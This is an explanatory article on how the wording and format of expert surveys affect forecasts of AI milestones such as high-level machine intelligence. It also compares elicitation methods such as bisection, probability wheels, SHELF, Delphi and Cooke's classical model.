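# Eliciting expert probability distributions for AI milestones: how question wording affects median forecasts

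## Probability curves for the date of an AI milestone

AI researchers have been answering surveys about the future of their field since at least 1972. They are usually asked when a milestone will be reached, such as machines that can do everything human workers do. In most surveys since 2009, respondents give the years by which they see a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that the milestone will have been reached. The published headline is usually the year given a 50 percent chance. That year depends on what the experts believe and also on how the survey's designers worded the question and combined the answers.

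The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023, shows how much question wording can affect forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,714 forecast "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 forecast "full automation of labor" (FAOL), the point at which machines could do the same for every occupation. Under both definitions, respondents were to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The combined forecasts put the 50 percent year at 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, although one would expect the dates to be close because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Grace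 and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the 69-year gap.

### One expert's curve

An expert might give a milestone a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2030, a 50 percent chance by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2070. Plotting these probabilities against the years and joining the points gives her cumulative curve, which shows the probability that the milestone will have arrived by each year. If T is the date of arrival, the curve is F(t) = P(T ≤ t), and her answers are F(2030) = 0.1, F(2040) = 0.5 and F(2070) = 0.9. The curve never falls, because anything that has arrived by 2040 has also arrived by 2041.

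Each of her three years is a percentile point, the year by which she gives the milestone a stated chance of having arrived. Her 50 percent year, 2040, is her individual median. Her answers also place 40 percent of the probability in the ten years after 2030 and another 40 percent in the thirty years after 2040. The last 10 percent lies beyond 2070, but she doesn't indicate how far.

A survey designer can read this curve in either direction. A fixed-probabilities question names a probability and asks for the year, while a fixed-years question names a year and asks for the probability. The two questions are inverses, so a coherent expert gives matching answers to both. If asked for the chances by 2030, 2040 and 2070, the expert would have to answer 10, 50 and 90 percent to be consistent. For 2055, she should answer between 50 and 90 percent, or about 70 if her curve runs straight between those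 points.

In ESPAI, Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent and asked for the corresponding years. They gave the other half a set of years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probabilities. They assigned respondents at random, so the two halves should have held similar beliefs and produced similar curves, but the curves differed. Psychologists call this a framing effect, meaning that people answer the same question differently when its wording or form changes.

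In the study of judgment, anchoring is the pull of an estimate towards a number the person has recently seen or has in mind. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10 percent chance happen about one time in ten. Overprecision is the habit of giving ranges too narrow for one's stated confidence, as when 80 percent ranges like the expert's 2030 to 2070 contain the true date only half the time.

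### What "when do you expect it?" leaves open

A plainer question would simply ask the expert when she expects the milestone. She could honestly give several answers. If she takes the question to mean the likeliest single year, she will name one in the 2030s, where her curve climbs by about 4 percentage points a year, against 1.3 points a year after 2040. If she takes it to mean the even-odds year, she will say 2040. She might also have an average in mind, and an average needs an assumption about the ends of the curve. Suppose the first tenth of her probability centres on 2028 and the last tenth on 2120. Her mean date is then

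0.1 × 2028 + 0.4 × 2035 + 0.4 × 2055 + 0.1 × 2120 ≈ 2051.

Moving the last tenth of the probability out to 2300 changes the mean to 2069 but leaves the median at 2040. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a catalogue of 20 surveys, lists three that asked for predictions without probabilities. It cautions that these answers may or may not mean the same as the year by which respondents see a 50 percent chance of the milestone.

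Different people's answers are lopsided in the same way. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled 170 people in 2012 and 2013 about machines able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The median year by which respondents gave a 50 percent chance of such machines was 2040, and the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, which left far more room for answers after the median than before it.

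A curve also need not reach 100 percent, because an expert may think the milestone will never arrive. Müller and Bostrom put a "never" box beside each probability. Two people ticked it for 10 percent, seven for 50 percent and 28 for 90 percent. At least 21 of those 28 did not tick it for 50 percent, which fits a curve that passes 50 percent but flattens below 90. The published averages omit the "never" answers, which makes the group look more confident of an early date than it was.

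The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, splits the question in two. In April and May 2026, its panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. They then gave dates, assuming this would happen. The definition required a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance of such agreement, and gave 2039, 2050 and 2065 as the years by which the conditional probability reaches 25, 50 and 75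 percent.

That 2050 is easy to misread because it depends on the supposition. Without the supposition, an expert with exactly those answers sees a 40 percent chance by 2050 (half of 80 percent), a 50 percent chance by about 2057, and a 60 percent chance by 2065. The heading over the result in the institute's post gives 2050 without the condition, though the text below it includes one.

### Medians of people and medians of curves

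So far, "median" has meant one person's 50 percent year. In a survey with many respondents, it can also mean a group median or the 50 percent year of an aggregate forecast. A group median is the middle of all respondents' ranked answers to one question, such as Müller and Bostrom's 2040. An aggregate forecast is a single cumulative curve that analysts compute from many respondents' curves. ESPAI's 2047 and 2116 come from averaged curves.

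The median of experts' 50 percent years can differ from the 50 percent year of their averaged probability curve, even when both come from the same answers. Suppose three hypothetical experts have 50 percent years of 2040, 2038 and 2100, so the group median is 2040. If the first gives a 66 percent chance by 2052 (by linear interpolation), the second 75 percent and the third 9 percent, the averaged curve reaches 50 percent in 2052, twelve years after the group median. Changing the third expert's 50 percent year to 2200 would not move the group median, whereas the averaged curve takes account of how late the doubters expect the milestone.

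*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expects AI to assist 18 percent of US work hours by 2030. "The median expert" is shorthand for the middle of the panelists' individual medians on that question, and a different person may be in the middle on the next one. The spread of those medians measures disagreement between people, but not how unsure each person is. On the questions that let panelists express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues estimated that disagreement between forecasters made up 51 percent of the total variation and uncertainty within each forecaster's own answers made up 49 percent. A survey that collects only one best guess from each person misses the uncertainty within each person's answers.

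### Polls that offered only time bands

Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, reported the oldest poll with a detailed record in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). In the 1972 poll, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field estimated the number of years before a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level", before significant industrial spin-off, and before useful exchange with brain research. They were also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered that question called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. Michie gave almost no detail on method, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

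Müller and Bostrom reprint the answers on human-level intelligence as percentages: 1 for ten years, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. These add up to only 62, so they are probably head counts. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016) uses another 1973 publication of the same poll and gives 27 percent for twenty years or less, 32 percent for twenty to fifty years and 42 percent for more than fifty. If Müller and Bostrom's figures are head counts, they convert to 29, 31 and 40 percent for the same ranges, which is close.

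These figures are shares of people. Muehlhauser remarks that nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were, which limits what we can learn from the poll. Suppose all sixty-seven had held the same view, with roughly a 27 percent chance of arrival within twenty years, 32 percent in the next thirty and the rest later. They would all have ticked "twenty to fifty years" if they went by their median, or "more than fifty" if they went by the likeliest band. Either way, the chart would have shown complete agreement even though each person was very unsure.

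The answer bands were also coarse. The median answer was fifty years, or 2022, but Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that respondents seem to have had only five options, so someone who thought thirty-five years may have rounded up to fifty. Even so, she finds little sign of the wild optimism that early AI forecasts are famous for, since most later surveys up to the time she wrote had produced shorter estimates of thirty to forty years. Possible rounding weakens that comparison, but it doesn't change the finding that most respondents put human-level machines more than twenty years away.

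The second poll took place at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College on 13–15 July 2006. *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Moor, 2006) describes how the event celebrated the 1956 summer project there and considered AI's future. Over three days, participants used wireless devices to vote on several dozen multiple-choice questions. The organizers did not publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them and printed a selection. One question asked for "the earliest" that machines would simulate human learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 votes, 6 went to "within 10 years", 3 to 11–25 years, 14 to 26–50 years, 50 to "more than 50 years" and 50 to "never".

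The middle vote falls in "more than 50 years", a band with no upper end, so the poll has no median date. It is also unclear how voters read the question, since "the earliest" could mean the first year in which the milestone is reached or the first year in which it might be. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* relays Muehlhauser's suggestions that many voters were probably college students and that some may have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness. Another item from the same day was about when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, and "never" took 14 percent of the votes on it instead of 41. This hints that the phrase "every aspect" mattered, but the items cover different things, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

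Later surveys mostly moved to probabilities. The table lists the ones that matter most for the effect of wording.

| Survey | Respondents | Number | Form of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | British and American computer scientists | 67 | Time bands, no probabilities |
| AI@50, 2006 | Conference participants | 123 votes | Time bands and "never", no probabilities |
| AGI-09, 2009 | Participants at a conference on artificial general intelligence | 21 | Years for 10, 50 and 90 percent |
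| Future of Humanity Institute, 2011 | Participants at the Winter Intelligence Conference in Oxford | 35 | Years for 10, 50 and 90 percent |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Two conference groups, a Greek AI association, highly cited AI authors | 170 | Years for 10, 50 and 90 percent, each with a "never" box |
| ESPAI 2016 | Authors at two machine learning conferences | 352 | Fixed probabilities for some, fixed years for others |
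| ESPAI 2022 | Authors at two machine learning conferences | 738 | Fixed probabilities for half, fixed years for half |
| ESPAI 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 | Fixed probabilities for half, fixed years for half |
| LEAP, from 2025 | Computer scientists, economists, industry and policy experts | 339 | Monthly; 25, 50 and 75 percent points, plus probabilities of stated events |

A difference between two rows cannot be attributed to wording alone, because the respondents and the milestone also differ. The 2009 respondents were attending a conference devoted to building general AI, and people who choose that work may well be more hopeful about it than machine learning researchers at large. The milestone was passing a Turing test in 2009, "most human professions" in 2012 and "every task" in ESPAI. Better evidence comes from comparisons within a single survey, where the designers randomly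 assigned respondents different versions of a question.

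## Methods for drawing a probability distribution out of an expert

Baum (2010), in *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*, writes that he and his two colleagues adapted the questionnaire for the 2009 survey of general-AI researchers from earlier expert elicitations, in particular one about the effect of aerosols on the climate. Expert elicitation is the practice of turning a specialist's knowledge into a probability distribution, usually because there isn't enough data to estimate one. Its practitioners often work face to face with one expert or a small group, and they treat the first numbers a person gives as a starting point. AI surveys have mostly kept only the percentile questions from this practice.

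### Percentile questions and bisection

The quickest method is to ask directly for the 10, 50 and 90 percent years and fit a curve through them. Staël von Holstein and Matheson (1978) doubted this method in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, a guide for interviewers. In their experience, most people find it hard to state probabilities as numbers, and many who prefer to do so turn out to have little confidence in their first answers. They add that three percentile points are likely to look consistent but may still represent the person's beliefs poorly, because the interviewer can't tell from them whether the range is too narrow.

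Bisection replaces the percentages with choices between bets. Suppose an interviewer asks a researcher whether she would rather bet that HLMI will arrive before 2070 or in 2070 or later, with "never" counted as later. She picks the earlier period. He tries 2035, and she picks the later period. At 2048 she can't choose, so 2048 is her individual median. He then splits the period before 2048 in the same way, asking her to assume that HLMI arrives in that period, and she can't choose at 2037. He does the same for the period from 2048 onwards, and she can't choose at 2075. This gives four bands, each with a 25 percent chance: before 2037, 2037 to 2047, 2048 to 2074, and 2075 or later.

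As a check, he asks whether she would rather bet on the two middle bands or the two outer ones. If she picks the outer ones, her quartiles are too close together, and she might move them to 2035 and 2085.

Bisection is meant to spare people from handling percentages, but it creates an anchor of its own. Staël von Holstein and Matheson cite experiments in which people who named their median first then placed the quartiles too near it. They therefore prefer to use bisection late in an interview, as a check on other answers. They also advise stopping at the quartiles, since each question depends on earlier answers and the errors compound. A third round of halving would give the 12.5 and 87.5 percent years, so reaching the 10 and 90 percent years that AI surveys ask for would take more rounds than they recommend. In a variant, the expert splits the range into three equally likely parts and never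 has to name a median.

### Chips and the probability wheel

In the roulette method, or "chips and bins", the expert builds a histogram. The European Food Safety Authority used it for *Dietary reference values for sodium*, giving each expert 20 chips worth 5 percent each to spread over a row of intervals. The same researcher might place her chips for HLMI like this:

| Arrival of HLMI | Chips | Cumulative probability |
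|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 1 | 5% |
| 2030–2039 | 5 | 30% |
| 2040–2049 | 5 | 55% |
| 2050–2069 | 4 | 75% |
| 2070–2099 | 2 | 85% |
| 2100 or later, or never | 3 | 100% |

If the probability is spread evenly within each bin, her 10 percent year is 2032 and her median is 2048. Her 90 percent year falls in the last bin, which has no end date, so the chips don't determine it. She also can't express a chance smaller than 5 percent without more chips.

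The method's main purpose is to reduce overprecision. The expert sees the shape of her distribution as she builds it, and an empty bin prompts her to check whether she means to assign it zero probability. *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations* cites several studies suggesting that the format improves accuracy and counters overconfidence. However, *Comparison of Elicitation Approaches in Early Stage HTA Applied on Artificial Thymus*, a study in health technology assessment, found that respondents had more trouble understanding a histogram than a form with four fixed intervals, though its results seemed more precise.

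The probability wheel is a disk with a fixed pointer and two sectors, orange and blue, whose sizes the interviewer can adjust. He asks the expert whether she would rather win $100 if HLMI arrives by 2050 or $100 if the wheel stops with the pointer on orange. He first makes the orange sector much too small, then much too large, so that the early choices are easy. If she has no preference when orange covers 55 percent of the disk, her probability of HLMI by 2050 is 55 percent. With a milestone decades away, he must also specify that both bets pay out on the same date, or she would lean towards the wheel because it pays sooner.

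Staël von Holstein and Matheson found the wheel the easiest technique for most people. They also valued it because the blue sector keeps in view the chance that the event will *not* happen. It works best between 10 and 90 percent, since people can't judge the size of very thin sectors. For rarer events they suggest comparisons such as ten heads in a row (about 1 in 1,000). *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* reports an experiment on how best to use a wheel, which found a slight but consistent advantage for fixing the value and adjusting the probability. It did not compare the wheel with typed numbers.

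### The decision-analysis interview

These techniques became part of a longer interview, which Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein (1975) described in *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis*. Both worked at the Stanford Research Institute, later SRI International, whose consultants interviewed clients' experts about matters such as the sales of a new product. The 1978 manual divides the interview into five phases: motivating, structuring, conditioning, encoding and verifying.

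The interviewer first explains what the numbers are for and looks for reasons the expert might have to distort them. A sales manager may forecast low so that results will beat the forecast, while an AI researcher raising money for a company might have reason to forecast early dates. They then refine the definition of the quantity until it passes a "clairvoyant test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer without asking what the question meant. "When will we have human-level AI?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask which humans and which tasks.

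Conditioning is meant to reduce anchoring and bring out unstated assumptions. The interviewer names an extreme outcome and asks the expert to explain it as though it had already happened. For an AI milestone, he might ask her to imagine that it is 2100 and machines still can't do every task, and to explain why. If her explanation involves a major war, and her forecast had ignored wars, she should probably move some probability to later years.

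The manual includes a close simulation of a real interview with a marketing man who is forecasting yearly sales of a new machine. He first gives 2,000 as his high figure. When the interviewer asks what could push sales higher, he mentions inventory control, which reveals that he has been counting only the accounting market. He then raises his high figure to 3,000 to include other markets, and accepts about one chance in ten that sales will exceed even that.

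The interviewer starts to collect probabilities only at this stage. He uses the wheel for five to ten points, jumping between years in no obvious order, and hides his plot of the answers so that the expert doesn't try to fit a smooth curve. He then uses bisection to get a median and quartiles, compares them with the wheel answers, and asks her to resolve any conflicts. Next he shows her the curve and tells her what it implies. It might imply that arrival around 2035 or 2075 is more likely than arrival around 2055. She may believe that, if she thinks the timing depends on whether current methods are enough, or she may want to change her answers. He finishes by asking her to compare bets that she should find equally attractive if the curve matches her beliefs.

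A typical interview takes 30 to 90 minutes, and in about half of cases the preparation takes longer than collecting the probabilities. The justification for this effort comes largely from the SRI group's consulting experience. Research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky supports individual rules, such as not starting with the median, but the manual contains no measurement of how much a full interview improves a forecast's accuracy.

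### Protocols for groups

With several experts, an organizer also has to decide how much they should hear from each other. Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley of the University of Sheffield developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) for eliciting judgments from groups. As O'Hagan (2023) outlines in *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF*, each expert first makes individual judgments using the thirds, quartiles or roulette method. The group then discusses the results and settles on one distribution. The facilitator asks the members what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, so they can settle on a distribution even if they still disagree. They answer with probabilities for chosen ranges.

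Individual judgments at the start should limit anchoring on whoever speaks first, and the imagined observer lets people settle on a curve without conceding the argument. There is less evidence that the resulting distribution is more accurate. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) uses an elicitation for a clinical trial to compare SHELF's distribution with the experts' own and with those from two ways of averaging. This comparison shows how much the distributions differ, but not which is closest to the truth.

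Delphi, an older method, avoids open discussion. The experts answer separately, a coordinator sends round an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and everyone answers again, often over several rounds. Anonymity is meant to reduce deference to senior or forceful colleagues. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a recent method based on Delphi that includes open discussion. In the version that *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* applied to natural resource management, each expert gives lower, upper and best estimates, discusses the group's results with the others, and can then revise. The organizers average the second-round answers and do not seek consensus. They ask for both ends of a range to guard against overprecision and keep the scores anonymous to guard against peer pressure.

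The evidence for these two protocols is encouraging, but it comes from questions quite unlike AI milestones. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites research in which sharing information made Delphi-style forecasts more accurate, and early studies in which IDEA did well against prediction markets. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* adds that IDEA groups have accurately predicted which research findings would replicate. Replication forecasts can be checked fairly soon, and their accuracy doesn't establish that IDEA would help as much in forecasting a date in the 2060s.

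These workshops also take a lot of experts' time. To model how an oyster parasite spreads, *Co-designing and building an expert-elicited non-parametric Bayesian network model* brought 18 experts together for two days and split them into two groups to keep the discussion manageable.

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Those 18 experts also answered 15 calibration questions. Such questions are central to the mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model. The organizer asks experts for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of quantities whose true values the organizer knows or will soon learn, then gives more weight to the experts who do well. The method is meant to limit the influence of overprecise experts, who count as much as anyone else in an equal-weight average.

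An expert's three points divide the possible values into four ranges, to which she has given probabilities of 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent. Over 20 test questions, about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true values should fall in those ranges. If *s* stands for the shares that actually fell in each range and *p* for the expected shares, the mismatch is

I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

Cooke's calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large by chance. The analyst finds it by comparing 2 × 20 × I with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert with 2, 8, 9 and 1 true values in her four ranges scores about 0.83. An overprecise expert with 5 in each range scores about 0.00014, because half of the true values fell outside ranges that should have held 90 percent of them. Cooke weights each expert by this score multiplied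 by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, and gives no weight to experts below a chosen calibration cutoff.

Cooke's method has more quantitative evidence supporting it than the other protocols, though some of it is less convincing. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison across 45 studies in which Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 44, and higher than both equal weights and the single best expert in 27. But the comparison measured success with the method's own formula, on the same test questions used to set the weights, so the 44 out of 45 is weak evidence of how the method would perform on new questions.

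*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) measured performance on new questions, though with simulated experts. With eight experts and 20 test questions, performance weights without a cutoff gave an error score 13 to 19 percent lower than equal weights did. Optimizing the weights gave one or two experts nearly all the influence and produced little or no gain.

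For AI timelines, the harder problem is finding suitable test questions. An organizer could ask about next year's benchmark scores, but nobody knows whether people who predict those well are also better at predicting a milestone decades away.

### Rewarding an honest percentile

The error score in those simulations was the pinball loss, which penalizes a reported percentile according to how far it lies from the outcome and on which side. If a forecaster reports year x as her percentile point for probability q, and the milestone arrives in year y, her loss is

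q × (y − x) if y is x or later, and
(1 − q) × (x − y) if y is earlier than x.

The expert in the earlier example has 10, 50 and 90 percent years of 2030, 2040 and 2070. If she reports 2070 as her 90 percent year, her loss is 0.1 × 30 = 3 points if the milestone arrives in 2040 and 0.9 × 10 = 9 points if it arrives in 2080. Reporting 2071 instead would add 0.1 to her loss if the milestone arrives by 2070, which has a 90 percent chance, and subtract about 0.9 if it arrives later, which has a 10 percent chance. The expected increase and decrease are both about 0.09, so she gains nothing by changing her answer.

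If she had reported 2060 instead, she could lower her expected loss by giving a later year. On her curve, with straight lines between the points, the chance of arrival by 2060 is about 77 percent, so moving her answer one year later adds 0.1 × 0.77 = 0.08 to her expected loss and subtracts 0.9 × 0.23 = 0.21. In general, her expected loss changes by F(x) − q for each year she moves her answer x later, where F(x) is her probability of arrival by year x. Her expected loss is lowest where F(x) = q, which is her true percentile point.

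The reward for honesty, however, is small and distant. If the outer tenths of her curve center on 2028 and 2120, as before, reporting 2060 instead of 2070 raises her expected loss only from 6.9 to 7.6 points. At $10 a point, the difference is less than $7, and at 5 percent interest a dollar due in 2070 is worth about 12 cents today. She would also have to believe that the survey's organizers will still be around to pay her. If the milestone never arrives, there is no y to compute a loss from. A wish to look sensible to colleagues could easily outweigh such a small incentive.

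### What a web form gains and loses

ESPAI respondents complete the survey alone in about 15 minutes. For the main milestones, each person enters either three years or three probabilities into a web form. Respondents receive no training beforehand and no feedback on their answers, and they don't see the probability curve their answers imply.

Surveys can reach far more experts than interviews can. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organizers wrote to around 20,000 researchers in 2023, offered $50 payments to encourage replies, and heard from 15 percent. Interviewing all 2,778 respondents for 30 to 90 minutes each would have taken between 1,400 and 4,200 hours. A larger sample also makes the group median more precise. If 18 experts were a random sample of their field, a 95 percent interval for the field's median would run roughly from the 27th to the 73rd percentile of everyone's answers.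 With the 1,714 people who forecast HLMI, it would run from about the 48th to the 52nd. A large sample also lets the organizers assign different wordings at random and measure the effect of each, which they couldn't do reliably with 18 people in a workshop.

A larger sample does not reduce errors that respondents share. If a questionnaire leads most people to give ranges that are too narrow, thousands of answers will have the same problem. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein of SRI expected this kind of trouble. In a 1972 conference version of their paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), they wrote that "questionnaires have dubious value" because they remove the interaction between analyst and expert. They accepted questionnaires as a first approximation, preferably for people with experience of the method.

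AI Impacts did part of an interviewer's job in advance by having test respondents take the survey while talking aloud about what they thought the questions meant. This can catch an ambiguous phrase before thousands of people see it, but not an assumption that one respondent makes later. It also can't correct what Staël von Holstein and Matheson call time bias, a tendency to give similar probabilities to an event whether the period in question is a month or a year. An interviewer who suspects this bias can ask about periods of several lengths and point out the mismatch.

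Contradictions between answers are also harder to spot in a survey. An interviewer who heard the same expert give 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation would ask her to explain the gap. Each ESPAI respondent sees a random selection of the questions, so many never see both versions and have no chance to resolve the contradiction.

Some of these losses are avoidable. O'Hagan's *SHELF* describes MATCH, a free online tool that follows much of the SHELF method and lets users enter quartiles or chips and watch the fitted distribution change as they edit their answers. A survey could show respondents their curves this way without hiring interviewers. Whether that would improve AI forecasts is an open question. One reason for doubt is that the SRI researchers found that computer interviews almost always produced distributions that were too narrow.

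Feedback on accuracy is much harder to provide. In a 1976 article in Howard and Matheson's collection, the petroleum engineer E. C. Capen mentions meteorologists who showed little or no bias in their probabilities, which he attributes to years of almost immediate feedback. A researcher who forecasts a date in the 2060s will have no such practice.

### How the LEAP panel asks

LEAP also uses online surveys but requires much more effort from its panelists. As Murphy and colleagues describe, panelists give 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, probabilities of events, or a single best estimate, depending on the question. They see relevant historical data and detailed rules for how the organizers will settle each question. These rules serve much the same purpose as the clairvoyant test.

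They also write down their reasons, and the experts average 92 words per answer. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes on five or six questions. That is seven to nine minutes per question, roughly half the time an ESPAI respondent spends on the whole survey.

Experts receive $2,000 for a full year's participation and can win prizes for accuracy and for the best-argued reasons. The accuracy prizes are most useful for questions that resolve soon. The organizers settle some questions with outside data and others with the panel's own later answers, so a forecast of when most panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists can earn a prize only if the panel lasts that long. Panelists also get chances to reconsider their answers. In the 2026 wave that covered AGI timelines, the Forecasting Research Institute for the first time repeated a question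 from the summer of 2025.

LEAP's percentile points leave a quarter of each panelist's probability below the range she states and a quarter above it. Murphy and colleagues fit a distribution to each panelist's answers to estimate the rest, but they caution that the tails in particular depend on the shape they assume.

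## What asking for 10, 50 and 90 percent points does to the answers

Three small surveys between 2009 and 2013 made 10, 50 and 90 percent points the usual format for AI surveys. Psychologists have tested many ways of asking for a range, mostly on trivia and short-term forecasts, and found that the form of the question strongly affects how wide a range people give. There is much less evidence that the form affects the middle of the range, which supplies the headline year.

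### Three surveys that set the pattern

The earliest of the three surveys took place in March 2009 at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence in Washington, DC. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that 17 of the 21 respondents were doing AI research. The respondents forecast four milestones: passing a Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a human, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond the human level.

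According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, respondents gave a best-guess year for each of these milestones and the years by which they saw a 10, 25, 75 and 90 percent chance of reaching it, with and without a large increase in funding. A complete set of answers would contain 40 dates. Extra funding changed the forecasts by only a few years. For the Turing test, the group medians were 2020 for 10 percent, 2040 for the best guess and 2075 for 90 percent.

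In January 2011, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford handed out a paper form at its Winter Intelligence Conference. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports that 35 people returned it, a response rate of about 41 percent. Assuming that no global catastrophe halts progress, respondents answered the question "by what year would you assign a 10%/50%/90% chance" of human-level machine intelligence, with "never" offered as a possible answer. The median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150.

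Müller and Bostrom kept their wording close to these earlier questionnaires to allow comparison of the results. They asked respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption" and to pick the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent probability "for such HLMI to exist". HLMI here means machines that can do most human professions. Before this question, they asked which research approaches would contribute most, partly to get people thinking about what HLMI would take. Everyone got both questions, so the results can't show whether the first one affected the dates.

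| Survey | 10% | 50% | 90% | Years from the survey | Gap before and after the 50% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 | 11, 31, 66 | 20 and 35 years |
| 2011 poll | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 | 17, 39, 139 | 22 and 100 years |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10, 28, 63 | 18 and 35 years |

The last row counts from 2012, when about two-thirds of Müller and Bostrom's answers came in.

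The answers in all three surveys are skewed towards late dates, with a longer gap between the 50 and 90 percent years than between the 10 and 50 percent years. If the two gaps in Müller and Bostrom's medians were equal, the 90 percent year would be 2058 instead of 2075. In the 2011 poll, the later gap is more than four times the earlier one. ESPAI 2023 has the same skew. AI Impacts lists its 10, 50 and 90 percent years as 2027, 2047 and 2186, though these are points on an aggregate forecast and not group medians.

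Some skew is to be expected because there is more room for late dates than for early ones. Some may also come from how people construct ranges. Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, had students estimate quantities such as the area of Singapore. The students seemed to set the ends of a range by multiplying and dividing their best estimate, rather than by adding to it and subtracting from it. For unfamiliar quantities, the high end was about 2.0 times the best estimate, and the best estimate was about 2.1 times the low end.

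AI researchers who treat waiting times like this would produce a late skew automatically. Müller and Bostrom's 10, 28 and 63 years rise by factors of 2.8 and 2.3, and the AGI-09 medians by 2.8 and 2.1, so neither set leans late when measured as ratios. The 2011 poll fits less well, with factors of 2.3 and 3.6. This is only a possible explanation, since Block and Harper did not ask about dates and the survey figures are group medians.

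### What three group medians leave out

The median years 2022, 2040 and 2075 may not be the views of a typical respondent, or of any respondent. Suppose one expert gives 2020, 2060 and 2070, a second gives 2030, 2035 and 2150, and a third gives 2045, 2050 and 2065. The group medians are 2030, 2050 and 2070, each from a different expert. These medians are evenly spaced, although no expert gave evenly spaced years.

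Müller and Bostrom's results by group show how much this can matter:

| Group | Answers | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Highly cited AI authors | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

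The Greek association has both the earliest 10 percent median and the latest 90 percent median. Its members may each have been very unsure, or some may have expected HLMI soon and others much later; the medians are compatible with both. The overall 50 percent year depends heavily on one group. Three of the four groups have medians of 2048 or 2050, but the overall median is the same as that of the people from the general-AI conferences, who gave 72 of the 170 answers.

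In *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) emphasize that the experts at AGI-09 also differed sharply on both the timing and the order of the milestones.

Another problem with the AGI-09 form is that "best guess", like "when do you expect it?", could mean the most likely year, the median or the mean. AI Impacts notes that Participant 17 seems to have meant something other than the median, while the other answers are consistent with it. This is a weak check, because all three can fall between the 25 and 75 percent years. For the expert with 10, 50 and 90 percent years of 2030, 2040 and 2070, the 25 and 75 percent years are about 2034 and 2059, and her most likely year (around 2035), median and mean (2051) all lie between them. The two later surveys avoided the ambiguity because their questions specified the 50 percent year.

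Respondents also round their answers. Sandberg and Bostrom say respondents to the 2011 poll typically rounded to the decade. Of the 15 years they report (the minimum, quartiles, median and maximum for each probability), 13 end in zero. Müller and Bostrom's respondents could choose any single year, yet the 10 percent medians for the two largest groups were 2022 and 2023. These people may have been rounding to "ten years from now".

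Rounding makes a group median less informative about small changes in opinion. If many people answer 2040 or 2050 and few answer anything in between, one or two changed answers can move the median by a decade. Opinion could also shift by three or four years without moving the median. At AGI-09, the median 10 percent year was 2020 for the Turing test, the third-grade milestone and Nobel-quality science, even though the best guesses ranged from 2030 to 2045.

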